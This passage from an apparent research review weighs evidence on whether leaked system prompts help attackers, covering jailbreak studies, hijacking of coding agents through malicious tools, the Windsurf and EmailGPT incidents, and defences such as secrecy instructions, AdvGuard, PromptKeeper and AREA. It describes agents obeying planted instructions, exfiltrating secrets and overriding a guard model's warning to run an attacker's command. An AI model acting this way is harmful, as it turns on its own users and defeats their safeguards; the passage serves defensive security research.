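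This experiment is mainly relevant to one of the five mechanisms by which a leak could help, the private copy. A string of gibberish contains no rule or exception to exploit, so an attacker would mainly use it to practise against. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

The most recent comparison used far more capable attackers. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses to keep its AI assistants to their intended tasks. The filter is a language model that reads a list of the requests an assistant should accept, then allows or blocks each message. The researchers had six models, including Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, try to get forbidden requests past it over several turns. The attackers knew one of three things: the general architecture; the exact filter model and the structure of its prompt; or the word-for-word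 list of accepted requests.

The list helped the attackers most. When they had it, the filter still blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable model, compared with at least 90% in every other condition. Attackers who already knew there was a filter gained nothing from learning which model it used. The list was probably more useful because an attacker who has read it can try to make a forbidden request resemble a permitted one.

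These thresholds don't show how much disclosure helped the attackers. Block rates of 86% with the list and 91% without it would fit them, but so would 86% and 99%, so the gain could be 5 points or 13. The attacking models also refused to take part in 17% to 71% of first-turn attacks, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers counted these refusals. If half the attackers refused in every condition and each refusal counted as a block, a true gain of 10 points would appear as 5.

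Pal and colleagues consider disclosure of the list a fairly low risk in practice. Their filter outputs only a decision to allow or block, so it can't output its instructions as a chatbot might. The experiment shows that knowing a defence's exact rules can help an attacker even against a modern filter, but it doesn't test a chat model whose own system prompt has leaked.

Unlike the banking-agent test, which tried both correct and wrong names, neither experiment gave attackers false information for comparison. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* reports that choosing the best of several attack wordings for each task raised success by 2.5%, more than half as much as knowing the correct names did.

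### Attacks optimised against the defence

Researchers more often test attackers who adapt to a defence than attackers who simply read it. These tests usually concern indirect prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined two prompt-based defences. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human testers made 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

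The rise from 1% to 95% shows that these defences were much less secure than the fixed attacks suggested. But the adaptive attacker also had a search that the fixed attacks lacked, so we can't tell whether knowledge of the prompt caused the rise. The comparison between Wu and colleagues' baseline and their automated search has the same problem.

Google DeepMind avoided the problem by using the same search methods in both conditions. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) used three automated methods to search for malicious instructions that would make Gemini 2.0 disclose a user's passport number through a calendar entry. In one condition, they ran the search against an undefended model and added a defence only for the final test. In the other, the defence was present throughout the search. Four of the eight defences they tested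 changed the model's prompt or the text it retrieved, and the other four were designed to detect attacks.

Attackers who had practised against the defence did at least as well as those who had practised against the undefended model in 16 of the 24 combinations of method and defence. This is fairly weak evidence that such practice helps. If it made no difference and each combination were an independent coin toss, a count of 16 or more would occur about 8% of the time, and more often when ties are counted in favour of practice, as they are here. In the other eight combinations, practising against the defence led to worse attacks. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the search a noisy signal without making the model any safer, so instructions written against the undefended model worked better.

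An attacker who builds a private copy from a leaked prompt could have the same difficulty. The copy would reproduce the defence, but the attacker may still learn little about which attempts are closer to succeeding. The copy also has to use the same model as the target. In a separate test, instructions that Shi and colleagues had optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. New attacks optimised against Gemini 2.5 succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario.

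Some defences seem to withstand adaptation better than others. *PromptArmor* (2025) tests a guardrail for agents, with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model. The researchers used an automated tool to generate attacks against agents with and without the guardrail, and kept the five best attack templates from each run. Both sets had consistently low success rates against the guardrail. This shows that adapting attacks to a defence doesn't guarantee they will succeed, though a stronger search might still have broken the guardrail, as happened with Spotlighting.

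Even recent work on jailbreaks often leaves out attackers who know the defence. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) proposes a defence that rewrites each user message according to a rule before the model receives it. The paper distinguishes attackers who don't know about the defence, those who know that one exists, and those who know the rule. But its experiments use only fixed attacks, so they test the defence only against attackers who don't know about it, and the paper claims no robustness against those who know the rule.

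### Jailbreaks that work without the prompt

A leaked system prompt may add little to an attack that would have succeeded without it. *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, April 2025), from the security company HiddenLayer, reported that one general jailbreak template worked on models from all the major providers, with minor adjustments for some.

Independent tests of finished products support the same conclusion. In *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 popular AI web products by hand, with results up to 10 November 2024. The testers used six published techniques that take a single message and two that take a whole conversation. They tried each technique 25 times for each goal on each product. The goals included system-prompt leakage and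 five kinds of harmful content, such as malware and hateful text.

All 17 products were vulnerable to some form of jailbreaking. Single-message techniques produced harmful content in 20.7% to 28.3% of attempts, depending on the kind of content, and multi-message techniques in 39.5% to 54.6%. System prompts leaked far less often, in 1.6% of single-message attempts and 0.2% of multi-message attempts. The single-message figures are averages over techniques whose success rates varied widely. One technique, which hides the request in a story, produced harmful content in more than half of attempts.

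Unit 42 scored leakage and jailbreaks separately, but its results still give an upper limit on how much a leaked prompt would help. Even if knowing the prompt made every jailbreak succeed, trying to extract it first would add at most *r* × (1 − *s*₀) to the chance of success, where *r* is the leakage rate and *s*₀ is the jailbreak success rate without the prompt. This limit is about 1.3 percentage points with the 1.6% leakage rate and the single-message jailbreak rates, and about 8 points with the best extraction technique, which worked 9.9% of the time.

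The limit depends on how well the attacker extracts prompts. Unit 42 mostly used techniques meant to produce harmful content, and unsurprisingly these techniques seldom disclosed a system prompt. Yang and colleagues used requests designed for extraction and got some prompt content from 89% of their applications. At that rate the limit would be around 70 points, which is too high to be much of a constraint. A jailbreak rate of 25% leaves plenty of room for a leaked prompt to raise it.

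Unit 42's goals were also ones that almost every provider trains its models to refuse, so the same technique can work on many products. A general jailbreak may be less effective against a rule specific to one product, such as the pharmacy chatbot's limit on doses, so an attacker would have more reason to look for the system prompt in that case.

Shu, Jin and colleagues (2024) divided their experiments similarly in *Counterfactual Explainable Incremental Prompt Attack Analysis on Large Language Models*. For jailbreaks, they combined 70 existing attacks with 100 harmful questions and decided they needed no set of system prompts. For prompt extraction and for hijacking, which means making a model disregard its system prompt, they used data from Tensor Trust, which include system prompts and attacks. They treated the three as separate tasks, but the Tensor Trust data would suit a test of the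 link between them, since the evaluator already has the system prompts.

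## Experiments and incidents with tool-using agents

A jailbroken chat model produces text, and any harm depends on what someone does with it. An agent, which is a model that can call tools repeatedly to finish a task, can do damage itself. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that an attack on an agent can change which tool the model selects, what values it passes to the tool and how it interprets the result. Most evidence on leaked prompts concerns coding agents, which run commands on a developer's computer and read files that may contain passwords.

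Researchers have taken control of several tool-using agents after obtaining their system prompts. But the published experiments did not try the same attacks without the prompt for comparison. In the two best-known incidents, the leak contributed less than later papers suggest.

### What an agent's prompt gives away

An agent's system prompt describes the tools and the format for calling them. It may also contain rules on command approval, the safeguard that makes an agent ask the user before it does something dangerous, such as deleting files.

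Products differ in how they decide which commands need the user's approval. In Cline, an open-source coding agent, the model marks each command as needing approval or not. If the user has switched on automatic approval, only the commands marked as needing approval are shown to the user before they run. This is a prompt rule, because it works only if the model marks commands correctly. Other agents use a tool permission, a fixed list of permitted commands that the software enforces regardless of what the model outputs. Someone who reads the prompt can often tell which kind of approval a product uses.

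The attacker is usually not the person using the agent. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) describes attackers who plant instructions in outside resources that developers import into their projects, so that the developers' agents run the attackers' commands. These attackers can't question a victim's agent, but they can install the same product and study their own copy, because the vendor's part of the prompt is normally the same for every customer.

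Recovering an installed agent's system prompt can be easy. In *Leaked Windsurf prompt*, Willison reports finding part of Windsurf's prompt by searching the installed application's files. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied eight coding agents, five of them open source, and intercepted the messages that their own copies of the agents sent to the language model. Neither method requires the model to disclose anything, and the victim has no chance to notice. For installed agents, the probability of recovery, *r* in the earlier arithmetic, may therefore be close to 100%.

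A private copy doesn't reveal everything in the victim's prompt, because coding agents insert details of the user's system, such as the working directory, and many add the project's own rule files. Some vendors also run part of the agent on their own servers, where outsiders can't inspect it.

Lee and colleagues found 15 security issues and ran arbitrary commands on five of the eight agents without the user's approval. They attribute the issues mainly to weak security policies, such as letting an agent work on files outside the project, and to programming errors. They had also read source code and reverse-engineered some of the products, so they did not rely on the prompts alone.

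### Six coding agents

*Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in connecting prompt recovery to a later attack. The 2026 revision covers six coding agents: Cline, Cursor, Trae, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code.

In the first phase, the researchers got each agent to disclose its system prompt through a tool call instead of a chat reply. Their method scored better than earlier extraction methods on 18 of 25 combinations of agent and model. They had no original prompts to check against, so they treat the scores as a ranking of methods, not a measure of how much they recovered. In the second phase, they connected a malicious third-party tool to each agent and tried to use it to make the agent run a command the user had not requested.

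The researchers tried each combination up to ten times and counted an attempt as successful if the agent called its command tool with the intended command, whether or not this would have caused damage on a real machine. On the older releases, the success rate averaged 73% and was at least 80% in 15 of the 25 combinations. An attack adapted from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark, never succeeded on the same combinations.

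The two attacks differed in more than what the attacker knew, so the difference between 0% and 73% doesn't measure the gain from disclosure. The successful attack used both the malicious tool's description and the results it returned, while the AgentDojo attack used only the description and had different wording. Liu and colleagues also tested a variant that put content similar to that of their own attack into the description alone, and its average success rate was 10%.

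| Average success on older releases | One channel | Two channels |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without the recovered prompt | 0%, with different wording | Not tested |
| Attacker with the recovered prompt | 10% | 73% |

Information from the prompt was clearly not enough, since the attackers had it in both cells of the bottom row and mostly failed with one channel. Whether it was necessary depends on how often a two-channel attack written without the prompt would work, which is the empty cell. A rate of 73% there would mean the prompt contributed nothing, while a rate of zero would mean it was essential. Both versions of the paper call extraction of the system prompt a prerequisite for the attacks in their case studies, but this describes the order in which the researchers worked, and they don't report trying the attacks without it.

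### How much the prompt may have contributed

Token counts in the paper's 2025 version suggest that the details of each system prompt mattered little. The attack text in the tool's description is the same length for Cursor, Trae and Copilot with every model they share, and so is the attack text in the tool's results. The researchers probably used the same text on all three, although the products come from different companies and have different system prompts. If so, the text is unlikely to have depended on anything found in only one of those prompts.

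The recovered prompts also showed that Trae and Cline restrict which commands the agent may run, for example by barring commands from outside sources unless the user confirms them. Cursor's prompt has no comparable rule. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, the attack succeeded in 20% of attempts on Trae and Cline, compared with 90% on Cursor. This suggests that the restrictions made the attack less likely to succeed even though the attackers had read them.

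Liu and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the restrictions. That may be right for GPT-5, but for the other models that Cursor shares with Trae or Cline, the products' rates differ by at most 20 points and are sometimes equal. The products also differ in ways other than their restrictions. Still, nothing in the GPT-5 result suggests that disclosure cancelled the rule.

According to the paper, GPT-5 strongly resisted the first phase, yet Cursor running GPT-5 was among the easiest targets in the second. This may be because an attacker can extract a product's prompt while it runs a model that leaks more readily, then use that prompt to attack a customer who uses GPT-5. If so, one model's resistance to leaking the prompt protects a product only if every other model the product offers also resists.

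The prompts may well have helped more generally, by showing the researchers how coding agents describe tools and what format they expect in a call. An attacker could learn much of this from Cline's public source code, without a leak. A fair test could therefore give one group of attackers the target's own prompt and another group the prompt of a different coding agent, which would serve as the plausible false prompt in the four-group design. The difference between the groups' results would show what the target's own prompt adds to general knowledge of such products.

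Controlled tests of other kinds of information suggest that attackers benefit from knowing about the victim. *APEX-Harm* (2026) compares attacks on workplace agents by attackers who do and don't know keywords from the user's task. Those who knew the keywords could name planted files to fit the task, which generally raised the success rate. In the test on a banking agent described earlier, using the correct names of the user and the model added about four points. A leak of the developer's instructions wouldn't reveal the user's name or current task, because a product's shared prompt contains neither.

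### Newer releases and hidden tool descriptions

The revised paper repeats the attack on newer releases of every agent except Copilot, because GitHub had suspended new individual subscriptions. It also tests several older models on the newer releases, which makes it possible to separate changes in the agent from changes in the model.

| Agent | Sonnet 4: older release, then newer | Sonnet 4.5: older release, then newer | Newer release with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 | Newer release with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
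|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60%, then 0% | 70%, then 0% | 0% | Not available |
| Cursor | 100%, then 10% | 100%, then 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Cline | 100%, then 90% | 100%, then 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Windsurf | 60%, then 50% | 90%, then 100% | 0% | 100% |

With the model held constant, attack success fell sharply on Claude Code and Cursor but hardly changed on Cline and Windsurf. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an architectural change called progressive disclosure. An agent normally copies the full description of every connected tool into the prompt, including descriptions written by strangers. Claude Code and Cursor now give the main model only the tools' names, so the malicious description doesn't reach it. Without that description, nothing prompts the model to call the malicious tool, so the second channel is blocked too.

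Progressive disclosure also leaves less in the prompt to leak, but the attack probably failed for another reason. An attacker who knew exactly how Cursor handles tools would still have to get text into the model's context, so progressive disclosure would be useful even if Cursor published its whole prompt.

The researchers call this separation the decisive layer of defence and describe model training as complementary but insufficient. Their results support this for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was hijacked every time on Cline, Windsurf and Trae but only 30% of the time on Cursor. They don't support it for the two newer Claude models, which resisted all attempts on Cline and Windsurf without the separation. GPT-5.5 was in between, hijacked 20% of the time on Cline, 10% on Windsurf and never on Trae or Cursor.

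These percentages come from small samples. A true success rate of 26% would produce no successes in ten attempts about 5% of the time. The newer releases may also contain other changes that helped, and an attack designed around progressive disclosure might do better. All the models in the table now have successors.

A newer model was sometimes easier to attack than an older one. In the 2025 version, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded every time on Cline, Cursor, Trae and Copilot, while attacks on the older Sonnet 3.7 succeeded at rates between 20% and 80%. Liu and colleagues think this was because the newer model was better at completing the steps. The later Claude models were harder to attack, presumably because their training made them refuse.

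The attack also assumes that the user installs the malicious tool. Two scanners that inspect tools for suspicious patterns flagged it on all six agents. However, the researchers had not tried to disguise the tool, and they don't know whether the scanners would flag a disguised version.

### The overridden guard model

One of the paper's case studies concerns an older release of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 as the main model. Before running a command, the agent sent it to a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, for a safety check. Haiku received only the command, without the misleading text that surrounded it, and correctly flagged it as an injection.

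The agent then passed this verdict to the main model as advice. The main model, which had read the text from the malicious tool, treated the warning as a false alarm and called the command tool. That tool ran the command without checking it.

The guard could not block anything, even though it used a separate model to do the checking, as an external filter might. It worked only if the main model followed it, so in practice it was no stronger than a prompt rule. If the application had blocked every flagged command, this attack would have failed. Harmless commands flagged by mistake would also have been blocked, unless the user could approve them.

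There is little sign that leakage contributed to this failure. The researchers had already recovered Claude Code's prompt, as Zheng and colleagues also did in *Just Ask*, and they may have learned from it how the agent handles warnings. But they don't mention any line of the prompt when they explain the override. The main model made its mistake because of text from the malicious tool, and an attacker who had never read the prompt could have supplied the same text.

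To show that the leak mattered, the researchers would have needed to repeat the attack with text written by someone who didn't know about the guard. If the main model then heeded the warning more often, knowledge of the guard would be part of the cause. The paper warns that hidden defences such as separate guard models make it hard to tell whether a result is due to the main model or the rest of the agent.

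### The Windsurf report

Yang and colleagues cite two incidents as evidence that leaked prompts can enable serious attacks. The first is the misuse of Windsurf's web-reading tool, mentioned earlier. The security blog Embrace The Red originally reported it in the post *Hijacking Windsurf*.

The post's author always starts by checking a new product's system prompt for tools that an injected instruction could call. Windsurf's web-reading tool stood out because a request to a website can send data out as well as bring it in. Windsurf also let the model use this tool without asking the user.

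The demonstration began with instructions planted in a source code file. When the developer asked Windsurf to analyse the file, the agent followed the instructions and sent secrets from the developer's computer to an outside server. The attack succeeded because the model obeyed text in a file and could access the internet without an approval step. The leaked prompt helped the author find the weakness, but it didn't create either condition.

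The same post describes a second attack, which achieved the same kind of data theft because Windsurf loads images from untrusted websites. The author had found a similar flaw in GitHub Copilot the year before and calls this type of flaw one of the most common in AI applications. Nothing in the post suggests that Windsurf's prompt was needed to find the flaw in Windsurf.

An attacker without the system prompt could probably have found the web-reading tool by asking their own copy of Windsurf to read a page and watching what it did. The post doesn't give enough information to estimate how much time the prompt saved, which may have been an hour or a week. It also doesn't include the planted text, so readers can't tell whether the attack depended on the tool's exact name.

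The recommended fixes are to require approval before the agent contacts untrusted servers, to limit it to a list of trusted sites, and to stop it from loading images or opening links from anywhere else. Keeping the prompt secret is not among them. Embrace The Red reported the flaws on 30 May 2025 and published the post about three months later. By then, Windsurf had acknowledged the report but had not answered questions about a fix. The post describes a proof of concept and mentions no real victims.

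### EmailGPT and CVE-2024-5184

The second incident concerns EmailGPT, a browser extension that helps people write emails in Gmail. According to Yang and colleagues, crafted messages could make the assistant expose its system prompt and bypass its controls, which led to unintended disclosure of data. Together with the Windsurf case, this suggests that a system-prompt leak can lead to further harm.

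The original source is Alshehri's *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory* (2024), published by the security company Black Duck. According to the advisory, an attacker could take over the service's logic and make it leak its built-in prompts "and/or execute unwanted prompts". The leak and the misuse are therefore two possible results of one prompt injection flaw. The advisory doesn't claim that the misuse depended on the leak. NVD's *CVE-2024-5184 Detail* (2024), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, repeats the description and doesn't add that claim.

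Alshehri lists three harms: loss of intellectual property, denial of service, and the cost of repeated requests to the AI provider, which charges for each use. Only the first is related to the leaked prompt. Someone who can make the service answer any request can run up its bill without having read the prompt. None of the records mentions tools that the model could call, so the case also provides little evidence about agents.

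The advisory lists the main branch of the project's code as the affected software and links to its public GitHub repository. The built-in prompts were probably in that code, where anyone could read them, so extracting them through the chatbot would have given an attacker nothing new.

The severity scores also don't show which consequence of the flaw leads to another, because they estimate only how bad the consequences could be. Black Duck rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10 (medium), with a high loss of confidentiality and no effect on integrity or availability, even though its text mentions denial of service. *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, shows 9.1 (critical) for the same description.

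There is also no known attack from which to reconstruct the sequence. An assessment in the record at GCVE (2024), another vulnerability database, lists exploitation as "none". Black Duck tried to reach the developers three times between February and May 2024, received no answer, and advised users to remove the software.

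## Defences that keep the system prompt hidden

Developers can try to keep a system prompt hidden by telling the model not to disclose it, looking for extraction attempts in users' messages, checking replies before users see them, or replacing the text with numbers that people can't read. Each defence is meant to lower *r*, the probability that an attacker recovers the prompt. Most don't help if the prompt leaks through the application's own software, as it did in Open WebUI, or if an attacker can read it in a program installed on their computer.

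### Secrecy instructions

The simplest defence is a line in the prompt telling the model to keep the prompt secret. About 52% of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues found had such a line. Researchers have to test the same model with and without the line to learn how much it helps.

Zheng and colleagues tested three versions of a known system prompt on four models that were leading at the start of 2026: one with no protection, one with a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt, and one with a detailed warning that listed attack techniques, how to recognise them and how to respond. The table shows how similar the recovered text was to the original, so lower scores mean better protection.

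| Model | No protection | Plain instruction | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction reduced average similarity by 6.0% and the warning by 18.4%. On Claude Opus 4.5, similarity was 0.016 higher with the plain instruction, which may be due to chance. The warning probably worked better here than it would in practice, because it described the researchers' own catalogue of techniques, which the attacking agent apparently also used.

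Zheng and colleagues conclude from the scores above 0.5 that attackers could still extract substantial information. This is doubtful because they built these prompts from the models' self-descriptions, which a model could repeat without disclosing anything. If a reply that disclosed nothing scored 0.5, only the similarity above 0.5 could come from disclosure. The warning would then have removed about 60% of that similarity, and the plain instruction about 20%.

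In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) measured this kind of floor by also attacking a model that had no system prompt. They used real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and a similarity scale with a maximum of 100. Replies from an undefended Llama-3.1 8B averaged 91.0, compared with 73.2 when the same model had no system prompt. Adding a secrecy instruction to the prompt lowered the score only to 90.0, a change much smaller than the reported error. The instruction worked in 18% of cases when attackers asked for the prompt, but never when they reconstructed it from answers to ordinary questions, such as what the chatbot could help with.

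Some developers repeat the protective instructions before and after each user message, a technique known as the sandwich defence. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* tests this defence against PLeak, an automated extraction attack. The share of attempts that obtained the whole prompt fell from 74% to 48% on GPT-2, but only from 97% to 91% on the newer Qwen 2.5.

The latest commercial models may follow secrecy instructions more reliably. Several kept the planted code secret in the audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, but the audit did not test models without the instruction, so it can't show how much the instruction contributed.

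### Detecting suspicious messages

A filter can check each message before the model receives it. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to find and rewrite suspicious messages, but this lowered similarity only from 91.0 to 89.3. The filter missed many attacks. In one case, it removed an order to disregard the instructions but kept a request to process them, which could still cause a leak.

Filters designed for prompt injection can miss leakage attempts. Yang and colleagues found that DataSentinel, a leading injection detector, caught only 38.3% of their extraction requests. They explain that the detector looks for attempts to divert the model from its task, whereas someone who wants the prompt may just ask to see the earlier text.

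Attackers can also spread an extraction over many messages that each look harmless. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, from October 2026, proposes a detector called AdvGuard that examines the whole session. A small language model first scores each message and blocks those that look like obvious extraction attempts. The software converts the remaining messages into embeddings and links each one to the most similar earlier message, provided the similarity exceeds a threshold set from 10,000 harmless messages. Someone who keeps rewording the same request produces a growing cluster of links. The score of a cluster *C* is the sum of the similarities *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> between its linked messages:

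*s*<sub>*C*</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>*ij*</sub>.

Once a cluster contains 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether its score is unusually high. Ordinary use can also produce a high score, since a user who revises an essay ten times sends many similar messages. A neural network trained on the shapes of such clusters therefore makes the final classification, and if it detects an extraction attempt, the software blocks the rest of the session.

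The test mixed four kinds of attack with harmless messages, with about one attack message for every nine harmless ones. AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones, usually less than 1%. When the harmless messages came from real multi-turn conversations, it detected every attack and again wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless messages. Two commonly used filters tested for comparison detected only about 35% and 71% of the messages from LeakAgent, an attack that learns by trial and error.

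A false-positive rate of 3.4% could still be a serious problem for a product that attackers rarely target. Suppose that 100 of a product's 100,000 messages are extraction attempts. A detector with that false-positive rate that catches 95 of them also flags about 3,400 harmless messages, or about 36 for each attack it catches. If the false alarm is about a cluster, the user also loses the rest of the session.

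The requirement for 30 related messages also means that only the first stage can catch quick attacks, and most models in *Just Ask* disclosed something after a single request. On five collections of extraction requests, the first stage alone caught at least 95%, with a false positive rate of at most 1.2%. But in tests with multi-turn conversations it caught only 69%, and on one of the datasets it flagged 18.3% of harmless messages.

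The researchers also tested AdvGuard against PLeak and LeakAgent while they adjusted their messages to the replies. Attackers obtained the whole prompt in 1% to 9% of attempts, compared with 74% to 98% without a defence. This is good evidence that the detector can stop attacks that learn from ordinary replies and denials. However, neither attack was designed to evade AdvGuard, for example by making each message look unrelated to the last. The four target models were also all open, and one was GPT-2, from 2019.

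The paper acknowledges that attackers could paraphrase their messages or spread them over several identities, but argues that extraction would then require more resources. Its claims don't cover collusion between accounts or attacks hidden in documents or tool results. AdvGuard is fairly easy to add to a product because it doesn't need the system prompt or access to the model's internals. It adds an average of 33 milliseconds per message.

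### Checking replies before users see them

An external filter on replies can catch a leak however the attacker worded the message. The simplest kind checks for word sequences from the system prompt, which attackers can evade by asking for a paraphrase or a translation. A filter based on embeddings should recognise a paraphrase. However, the one that Jiang and colleagues tested was trained mainly on English text, and it let through system prompts that the model had translated into French.

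Their own method, PromptKeeper, uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of its reply. For a system prompt *p*, a user's message *q* and a reply with tokens *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>*n*</sub>, it calculates the average log-likelihood

*M* = (1/*n*) Σ log Pr(*r*<sub>*l*</sub> | *p*, *q*, *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*l*−1</sub>).

Before deployment, the operator calculates *M* for many replies generated with the system prompt and many generated without it. The software then checks which group each new reply's *M* fits better. The operator chooses how often a leaking reply may pass as safe, and Jiang and colleagues set this target at 5% in their main tests.

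If the reply appears to leak the prompt, PromptKeeper generates a new reply using a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions. Jiang and colleagues chose this over refusing because a refusal can itself leak information. They tested an email assistant whose prompt set a limit of 100 words. When the defence blocked suspicious replies, it blocked only those that mentioned a number close to 100, so an attacker could work out the limit by trying different numbers. With the dummy prompt, the assistant responded in the same way to every guess.

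In the researchers' own tests, PromptKeeper lowered similarity on Llama-3.1 8B to 73.1, about the same as for a model with no system prompt. Against attackers who reconstructed the prompt from ordinary answers, it lowered the score from 90.9 to 85.0, compared with 83.0 without a prompt. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't fully disclose. It also takes a lot of work when the system prompt changes from one message to the next, because the operator has to repeat the preparation for each version.

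Output checks can't prevent all leakage, even with better statistics, because a reply that follows the system prompt well reveals something about it, as a refusal can. Jiang and colleagues accept that perfect secrecy is possible only if the prompt is withheld from the model, which would make the prompt useless.

### Replacing the text with learned vectors

Language models convert each token into a vector (a list of numbers) before processing it. A developer can also give a model vectors that don't correspond to any word. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2025), Pape, Mavali and colleagues train such vectors to make the model behave as it would with the original prompt. Yang and colleagues call this method PromptObfuscation. A related method, SysVec, adds vectors to the model's intermediate layers. *You Can't Steal Nothing* (2025), which introduced SysVec, argues that developers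 mostly block known attack patterns, which leaves models vulnerable to new ones.

With either method, the model has no written instructions to copy, so even a new kind of request can't make it recite them. An attacker can still observe what the chatbot does and infer some of its rules. The developer also needs more control over the model than ordinary commercial access provides. Training the vectors requires access to the model's parameters, and SysVec must change the model's internal calculations each time it generates a reply.

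Pape and colleagues report that their hidden version has the same utility as the original prompt, but this depends on whether the training examples cover everything the prompt is supposed to do. If no example triggers the pharmacy's exception for pharmacists, the vectors may not preserve it.

### Seven defences compared

Yang and colleagues compared seven of these defences on the same prompts and attacks. Their benchmark, LeakBench, contains 50 system prompts, 200 extraction requests for each of three models, and about 5,000 harmless questions. GPT-4.1 rated, from 1 to 10, how much of the prompt each attack revealed and how useful the answers to the harmless questions were.

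Four of the seven defences add text to the prompt. Random insertion surrounds it with rare or irrelevant words, the repeated prefix puts a long meaningless sequence in front of it, and the fake prompt is a decoy for attackers to extract. Local lookup adds an instruction to refer back only to short pieces of text. The last two rows of the table come from a later test on the same benchmark, in which the researchers compared a secrecy instruction with their own defence, AREA.

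| Defence | Leakage: Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Usefulness: Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | 5.37 | 6.02 | 5.40 | 7.24 | 7.13 | 6.00 |
| Repeated prefix | 5.66 | 5.63 | 5.67 | 7.40 | 7.42 | 6.26 |
| Fake prompt | 5.51 | 6.20 | 5.25 | 7.11 | 7.21 | 6.30 |
| Local lookup | 6.08 | 7.09 | 6.39 | 7.63 | 7.59 | 7.09 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 | 5.85 | 2.53 | 3.99 | 5.57 | 4.45 |
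| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 | 1.12 | Not applicable | 4.34 | 5.34 | Not applicable |
| SysVec | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.95 | 3.98 | 4.36 | 4.13 |
| Secrecy instruction only | 4.73 | 6.14 | 5.76 | 7.29 | 7.64 | 6.64 |
| AREA | 1.57 | 1.40 | 2.06 | 6.53 | 7.13 | 6.27 |

The added text did little harm to ordinary answers but left a lot of leakage. Learned vectors almost eliminated leakage but, contrary to Pape and colleagues' claim, made the answers much less useful. Yang and colleagues trained the PromptObfuscation vectors on TruthfulQA, a general set of questions, and think these examples covered too little of what real system prompts do. Examples closer to each product's task might have preserved more of its behaviour.

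PromptKeeper also performed differently in LeakBench than in its original paper. Both studies tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. In the original paper it stopped almost all measurable leakage, but in LeakBench it stopped hardly any more than the added text did. Yang and colleagues argue that harmless replies to real, open-ended prompts vary so much in likelihood that the test often wrongly flags them as leaks. That explains the loss of usefulness but not the high leakage score, which may be due to the different attacks.

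A developer could reasonably choose a defence based on what the prompt is for. Some loss of detail may be acceptable in a simple character description, but it matters more in a prompt with many precise rules. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in three working agents that used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. PromptObfuscation preserved the behaviour of an agent with a short persona, but not of agents that had complex rules or had to look things up in a database.

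### Attention drift and AREA

Yang and colleagues use the term "attention drift" for the shift of a model's attention from the secrecy instruction to the attacker's message. To find where it arises, they compared the instruction and the message at each stage of the model's attention calculation. The two had about equally strong internal representations, and the next stage favoured the message only slightly. A clear difference appeared when the model scored each earlier token for relevance to the reply it was generating. Their explanation is that the reply responds to the user's message, so words in that message tend to score higher than an instruction further back.

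As noted earlier, the softmax function then magnifies the difference. Most scores are negative and contribute almost nothing, so the result depends on how many tokens have positive scores and how high those scores are. Yang and colleagues approximate the attention that a group of tokens receives, before normalisation, as

*N* × *ρ* × e<sup>*μ*</sup>,

where *N* is the number of tokens, *ρ* the share with non-negative scores and *μ* the average of those scores. With the reported values for successful attacks, this formula gives each token in the attacker's message about 1.2 times as much attention as a token in the secrecy instruction on the two Llama models, and 1.6 times as much on Mistral. These are modest advantages. The formula uses averages, however, so it underestimates the effect of a few very high scores, which the exponential function favours most.

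AREA, short for Attention Re-Anchoring, tries to reverse this drift. It keeps the written system prompt, adds a secrecy instruction with a fixed refusal sentence, and places eight learned vectors after it. Training adjusts only these vectors to minimise

λ<sub>*t*</sub>*L*<sub>attention</sub> + λ<sub>*b*</sub>*L*<sub>refusal</sub> + λ<sub>*u*</sub>*L*<sub>usefulness</sub>.

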